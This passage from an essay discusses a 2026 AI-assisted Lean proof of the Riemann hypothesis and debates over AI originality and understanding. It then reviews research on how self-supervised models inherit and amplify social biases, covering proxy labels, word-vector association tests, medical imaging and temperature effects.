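Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, whereas the simplified version of the unit distance proof takes a few pages. There is little doubt that the Riemann proof is correct. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes four machine checks, all of which finished without errors. One used a second, independently written checker that went through 1,484,729 definitions and results. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

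Alpöge traces the argument to a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a related problem about curves, and credits Claude with some of its most striking steps. On this account, the proof would combine an old strategy with new ideas. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts can't make sense of Alpöge's outline. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Transformation* also reports that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

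Mathematicians are making progress on reading the proof. McBurnett lists a version that is about 58 times shorter, at roughly 300,000 lines, and several expositions written with AI. Rubinstein's guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still reduced the proof to thirteen hypotheses without proving them. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to families of number fields, though the result so far depends on three published theorems being correct. Since others can extend the method, it probably contains something reusable, but it is still unknown whether that is a new idea or a very long arrangement of old ones.

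Zador, who is not a mathematician, looked for evidence in the code by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, an effective number of 12. When one of its steps used another, the two came from different fields 29% of the time, also the highest share of the five. Zador compares the AI's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. The figures fit the idea that AI proofs combine more fields than human ones do, but they are rough. Software assigned the steps to fields from the names of files and results, and a proof of 17 million lines has more room to draw on different fields than a short one. A proof that draws on many fields could also still contain a new idea.

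Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof might be mathematics' equivalent of move 37, the AlphaGo move that some commentators took for a mistake. The comparison is reasonable as a claim about AI's ability. But although Go players could see exactly which move was strange, mathematicians are still looking for a comparable step in the Riemann proof.

### Does frontier science need a new language?

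The sociologist of science Harry Collins would not be impressed by a new combination of known ideas. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that human intelligence is found in groups, not in individual brains. Nobody invents English alone, and it likewise takes a community of scientists to develop the words for an unforeseen problem. A language model can imitate a community's existing language very well because so much of it is on the internet. On this view, though, it can't do frontier science without taking part in the community creating the new language.

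Collins's example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. People had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what counted as data and what was noise.

Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, even ones beyond human ability, in a "closed space" with clean data or fixed rules. Mathematical problems, chess, Go and protein folding are all examples. He calls such research "hypernormal" science when scientists agree on what exists in a field and only lack the resources to explore it all. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute him. The two that experts have understood fit his account well, since the quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts and the unit distance proof used the existing language of number fields.

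The account has two weaknesses, though. First, a closed space can be enormous. If it includes much of mathematics and molecular biology, a system confined to closed spaces can still make many important discoveries, so the restriction is milder than Collins's title suggests. Second, writing a new definition is a separate achievement from getting a community to adopt it. A language model can write one, and some definition in the Riemann code could easily turn out to deserve a name. If mathematicians studied it, named it and built on it, they would have a new piece of language that started with a machine. Collins could reply that the people did the essential part, but the same is true when others later discover the work of an isolated human mathematician.

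Tao's lecture supports Collins more strongly. Tao describes "canonicalization", in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof instead of the first one, and connect it to neighbouring results. This requires broad agreement among people, and Tao considers it the stage least suited to AI. He also points out that AI's success depends on theories that people built in this way over centuries, because those theories are its training data. The unit distance proof supports this, since the model would have had far less to combine without the number theory of Golod, Shafarevich and others.

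### Must a proof give understanding?

De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has traditionally been something mathematicians can share and understand, with ideas that sustain and extend the discipline. It gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem without having to trust anyone else. A formal proof that only a machine can follow provides certainty but not that kind of reason.

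By this standard, the unit distance disproof is clearly a proof. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that a complete argument takes a few pages and assumes about a first or second semester of graduate number theory. The quasi-Riemann proof also meets the standard, at least for specialists. So the objection applies to the Riemann proof as it stood in November, not to AI proofs in general. If the expositions succeed, the same argument will count as a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense without a change to any step.

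The objection also has little bearing on originality, since an argument can contain a new idea before anyone understands it, and a clear argument may contain nothing new. Understanding an argument lets mathematicians find out whether it contains a new idea and use that idea elsewhere.

A readable argument can also be wrong. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a rival manuscript of about 940 pages by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and for human readers. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. According to McBurnett, they also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

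## Does learning without labels carry over fewer of the past's biases?

Decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or extra medical care, have no equivalent of a proof checker, which tests every proof the same way whatever data the model learned from. A model that repeats past patterns may also repeat past unfairness. Bias here means treating groups of people differently without good reason, which is separate from a model's inductive bias.

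Self-supervised learning may still carry over past biases, even though it avoids the labels that cause some of the best-known cases. *A study on the distribution of social biases* (2022) describes the expectation that learning without labels would reduce bias, but also warns that self-supervised models need so much data that developers often can't check it, and that this data may contain prejudices of its own.

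### How bias gets into a model

Past bias can enter by at least four routes:

- The labels may be prejudiced. If supervisors have underrated women, a hiring model that learns from their ratings will underrate women too.
- The labels may be accurate but stand in for something else. Police records count the crimes that police detect, so they partly reflect whom the police watch.
- The examples may be unrepresentative. A model that has trained on few photographs of dark-skinned women may do badly on them.
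- The raw data may contain associations, such as texts in which the nurse is nearly always a woman.

A label that stands in for something else is a proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much harm a reasonable-looking proxy can do. It examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

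The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, where patients with the top 3% of risk scores qualified automatically. Among patients at that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its label was the patient's medical costs, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and possible discrimination by doctors as reasons for the gap. Because of this gap, using predicted cost to measure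 illness understated how sick Black patients were compared with White patients.

The case also shows that a proxy can be partly a prejudiced label. The costs were recorded accurately, but they depended partly on doctors' decisions, so any unfairness in those decisions became part of the label.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. In the simulation, the percentage of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

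The manufacturer then checked its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the inputs or the training method.

A model that trains without labels can't learn from a prejudiced rating or a badly chosen proxy, so bias can't enter by the first two routes during pretraining, though it easily can afterwards. Insurance records contain costs, so a self-supervised model could learn to predict a patient's next bill from earlier ones. If a hospital ranked patients by that prediction, it would repeat the same mistake. Developers also usually add labels when they adapt a pretrained model to a particular task.

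### Stereotypes in unlabelled words and pictures

The early evidence on associations in raw data comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that methods such as Word2vec assign to words. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) tested vectors that a similar method, GloVe, had learned from web text. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under time pressure. People sort faster when a pairing, such as flowers with pleasant words, fits their associations.

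For word vectors, similarity takes the place of speed. If $A$ is a set of pleasant words and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones, the score of a word $w$ is

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.10 to the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.20. The effect size, which can't exceed 2, is the difference between the average scores of two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.

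Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were (effect size 1.50), and European American first names more strongly than African American ones (effect size 1.41). A similar preference appeared with names from an earlier experiment on job applications, in which otherwise identical CVs got 50% more interview offers with European American names.

The vectors also contained accurate information about the proportion of women in different occupations. Both the prejudices and the facts came from patterns in how words occur together in the training text.

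Image models gave similar results. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) tested two models trained on ImageNet without its labels. iGPT predicts the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 uses contrastive learning. In 8 of 15 tests, at least one of the models showed the same bias as people. For example, both associated men with careers and women with family.

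The standard for a positive result was lenient, since chance alone would produce a positive result in 10% of tests. Steed and Caliskan ran 15 tests on each of two models and got 13 positive results out of 30, when chance would produce about three. Several of the negative results came from tests with fewer than ten pictures per group, too few to rule out a bias.

### The same pictures with and without labels

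These studies show that self-supervised models can be biased, but not whether they are more or less biased than supervised ones. Goyal, Duval and colleagues at Meta compared the two in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) and reported that the self-supervised models were fairer. They had trained those models on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram images.

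One test used the model's representation to match a photograph of a face with the most similar face in another collection. A match counted as correct if both people had the same recorded gender. The table shows how many percentage points more often matches were correct for men than for women, and for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people.

| Training | Images | Size of model | Gap by gender | Gap by skin tone |
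|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | ImageNet | standard | 24 | 8 |
| Without labels | ImageNet | standard | 31 | 11 |
| Without labels | Instagram | standard | 9 | 7 |
| Without labels | Instagram | 10 billion parameters | 2 | 3 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the images and network design are the same. Removing the labels widened both gaps. The improvement came with the Instagram images, which show more people from more countries, and with the larger model. Self-supervised learning helped here only indirectly, by making it possible to train on a billion images, which nobody could have labelled by hand.

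A different test favoured training without labels, even when the pretraining images were the same. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same labelled pictures, then ran it on photographs of faces. The model pretrained on ImageNet with labels gave 6.0% of lighter-skinned women a non-human label, such as the name of an animal, compared with 0.2% for the model pretrained on ImageNet without labels. So whether training without labels carries over fewer biases can depend on which harm a researcher measures.

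The Instagram models were also better at recognising household objects from around the world, but a large gap remained between low-income and high-income homes. The biggest model recognised 59.7% of objects in low-income homes and 86.6% in high-income ones, compared with 48.3% and 77.9% for the supervised ImageNet model. More recently, Siméoni and colleagues found that DINOv3 did 23% worse on low-income homes than on high-income ones, and over 14% worse on images from Africa than on images from Europe.

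It is hard to predict which imbalances in the data will matter. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two models, each trained without labels on 904,170 photographs of the back of the eye. One model used photographs from London and the other used photographs from Shanghai. Performance differed between age groups, but sex and ethnicity had little effect.

### What newer comparisons found

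In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (August 2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues published a much larger comparison on chest X-rays. They trained networks on X-rays from one hospital in three ways: by contrastive learning without labels, by predicting labelled findings, and by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports. They then froze each network and used labels to train a simple classifier on its representations.

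They distinguished two kinds of unfairness. A classifier may be worse at telling sick from healthy patients in one group, which lowers its AUC for that group. Or it may give everyone in one group higher scores. If both the sick and the healthy patients in a group score 0.1 higher, the AUC for that group stays the same, but more of its healthy patients score above a shared threshold such as 0.5.

The researchers first tested 117 classifiers built on publicly available networks. The AUC did not differ significantly by race at either of the two hospitals that recorded patients' race. But at one of them, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race for 107 classifiers, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, it differed significantly for 54 classifiers, with a median gap of 6.

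The same pattern appeared with all three kinds of training, with racially balanced training data, and even with a network left at its random starting parameters. That last network had no pretraining, so pretraining can't have caused its gap. For this problem, adjusting the threshold may therefore help more than removing labels. But the comparison of training methods is imperfect, because all the trained networks started from versions of DINOv3, including those that then learned from labels.

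Other studies show that group differences can arise before a model gets any labels for its task. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learned by matching X-rays to reports, with no disease labels. It was about as accurate as radiologists on several findings, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. On a large set of X-rays from Boston, it was more likely to classify sick patients as healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40.

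A linear probe could also predict from CheXzero's representations whether a patient was Black, with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists looking at the same X-rays did barely better than guessing. That doesn't prove the model uses race in its diagnoses. CheXzero learned from reports that radiologists wrote, so its training data also includes human judgement.

In speech recognition, *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) found the same differences between groups of speakers in self-supervised models before and after labelled fine-tuning. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (2026) points out that if the bias is present before fine-tuning, fairer fine-tuning may not be able to remove it.

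More training without labels can make a network less fair. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tracked a network as it trained without labels on photographs of celebrities. The test was to predict from the network's representations whether a face carried the label "attractive". Between the 49th and the 200th pass through the data, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.8%, while a measure of unequal errors between men and women rose from 3.2% to 31.7%. Choosing a version by accuracy alone would therefore have made the predictions much less fair.

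Bias in a pretrained model doesn't always predict which groups will get worse results after developers adapt it to other tasks. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that many studies have found social stereotypes in CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. But when *From Global to Local* (2025) compared CLIP models before and after adaptation, the group with better results before didn't reliably have better results afterwards.

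*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) measured how the Pythia language models linked gender with occupations during pretraining. The 6.9-billion-parameter version became more accurate and more confident at predicting "male" than "female". It also predicted a gender more often than the 160-million-parameter version when the sentence didn't specify one. Stopping training earlier would have reduced accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7% and improved the fairness score by 92.5%.

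Pythia is a family of small, older base models. Today's chatbots go through much more training after pretraining, which could reduce these biases, hide them or add new ones. The Pythia results are therefore weak evidence about current products.

### How a 60 to 40 split becomes 100 to 0

A model can also exaggerate a bias in its data. Suppose a training text contains many sentences of the form "The doctor put on ___ coat", and the missing word is "his" in 60% of them and "her" in 40%. If nothing else in the sentence indicates the doctor's gender, a well-trained model will give the two words those probabilities. What it then writes depends on the temperature:

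| Temperature | "his" (%) | "her" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 16 |
| close to 0 | 100 | 0 |

Judging models by accuracy would favour the most extreme version. A model that always writes "his" matches the original text 60% of the time, while one that samples at a temperature of 1 matches it only 52% of the time, since $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

A low temperature helped the chess networks because it removed the players' scattered mistakes. It can also remove the answers of a minority of doctors, because it makes uncommon answers less likely whether they are right or wrong. The rarest answers shrink the most. If three answers have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the rarest to about 0.01%. If different companies' models give similar answers, the same minority views will be missing from all of them.

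This kind of amplification doesn't depend on whether the training data had labels. A supervised classifier normally reports the most likely category, so it does the same thing by default. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues in which models trained on gender-biased image collections were more biased than the collections themselves.

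### Training on what other models wrote

Amplification matters more when one model's outputs become training data for the next, as they now often do. Suppose a model writes at a temperature of 0.5, a second learns only from that text and writes at the same temperature, and so on. Each round squares the odds, so the share of "her" falls from 40% to 31%, 16%, 4% and then 0.2% after four rounds.

Keeping some of the original data limits the damage. If half of each round's training text is original and half comes from the previous model, the split settles at 75–25, which is still biased but doesn't eliminate the minority.

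Rare cases can disappear by chance, even at a temperature of 1. If something occurs in one text in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. A new model trained only on those texts would then have no examples of it to learn from. Researchers call this gradual loss of rare cases model collapse. My figures assume, unrealistically, that every model matches its training data perfectly and that nobody selects the outputs.

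Carefully selected synthetic data can even reduce bias. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes disease classifiers that were trained first on synthetic medical images and then on real ones. When the synthetic images had the same mix of patients as the real data, the classifiers inherited that data's bias. When the synthetic images represented every demographic group equally, the classifiers were fairer, with no loss of overall accuracy. This worked better than rebalancing the real images.

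Correcting the bias here requires labels that show which group each patient belongs to, although in Obermeyer's case labels were the source of the bias.

### New pictures, old stereotypes

Steed and Caliskan also gave iGPT computer-generated heads of five women and five men and had it complete each picture eight times. It drew 21 of the 40 female bodies in a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 male bodies, three were shirtless or in a low-cut top, and 17 wore a suit or other work clothes. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so a low temperature can't explain the difference.

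These people don't exist, so iGPT can't have remembered what they were wearing. It must have generalised the stereotypes from the pictures in its training data. Every output can be new and the outputs can still be biased as a group, because this kind of bias shows up in the proportions across many outputs. For example, a model could write a million sentences that nobody had written before and still make 60% of the doctors men.
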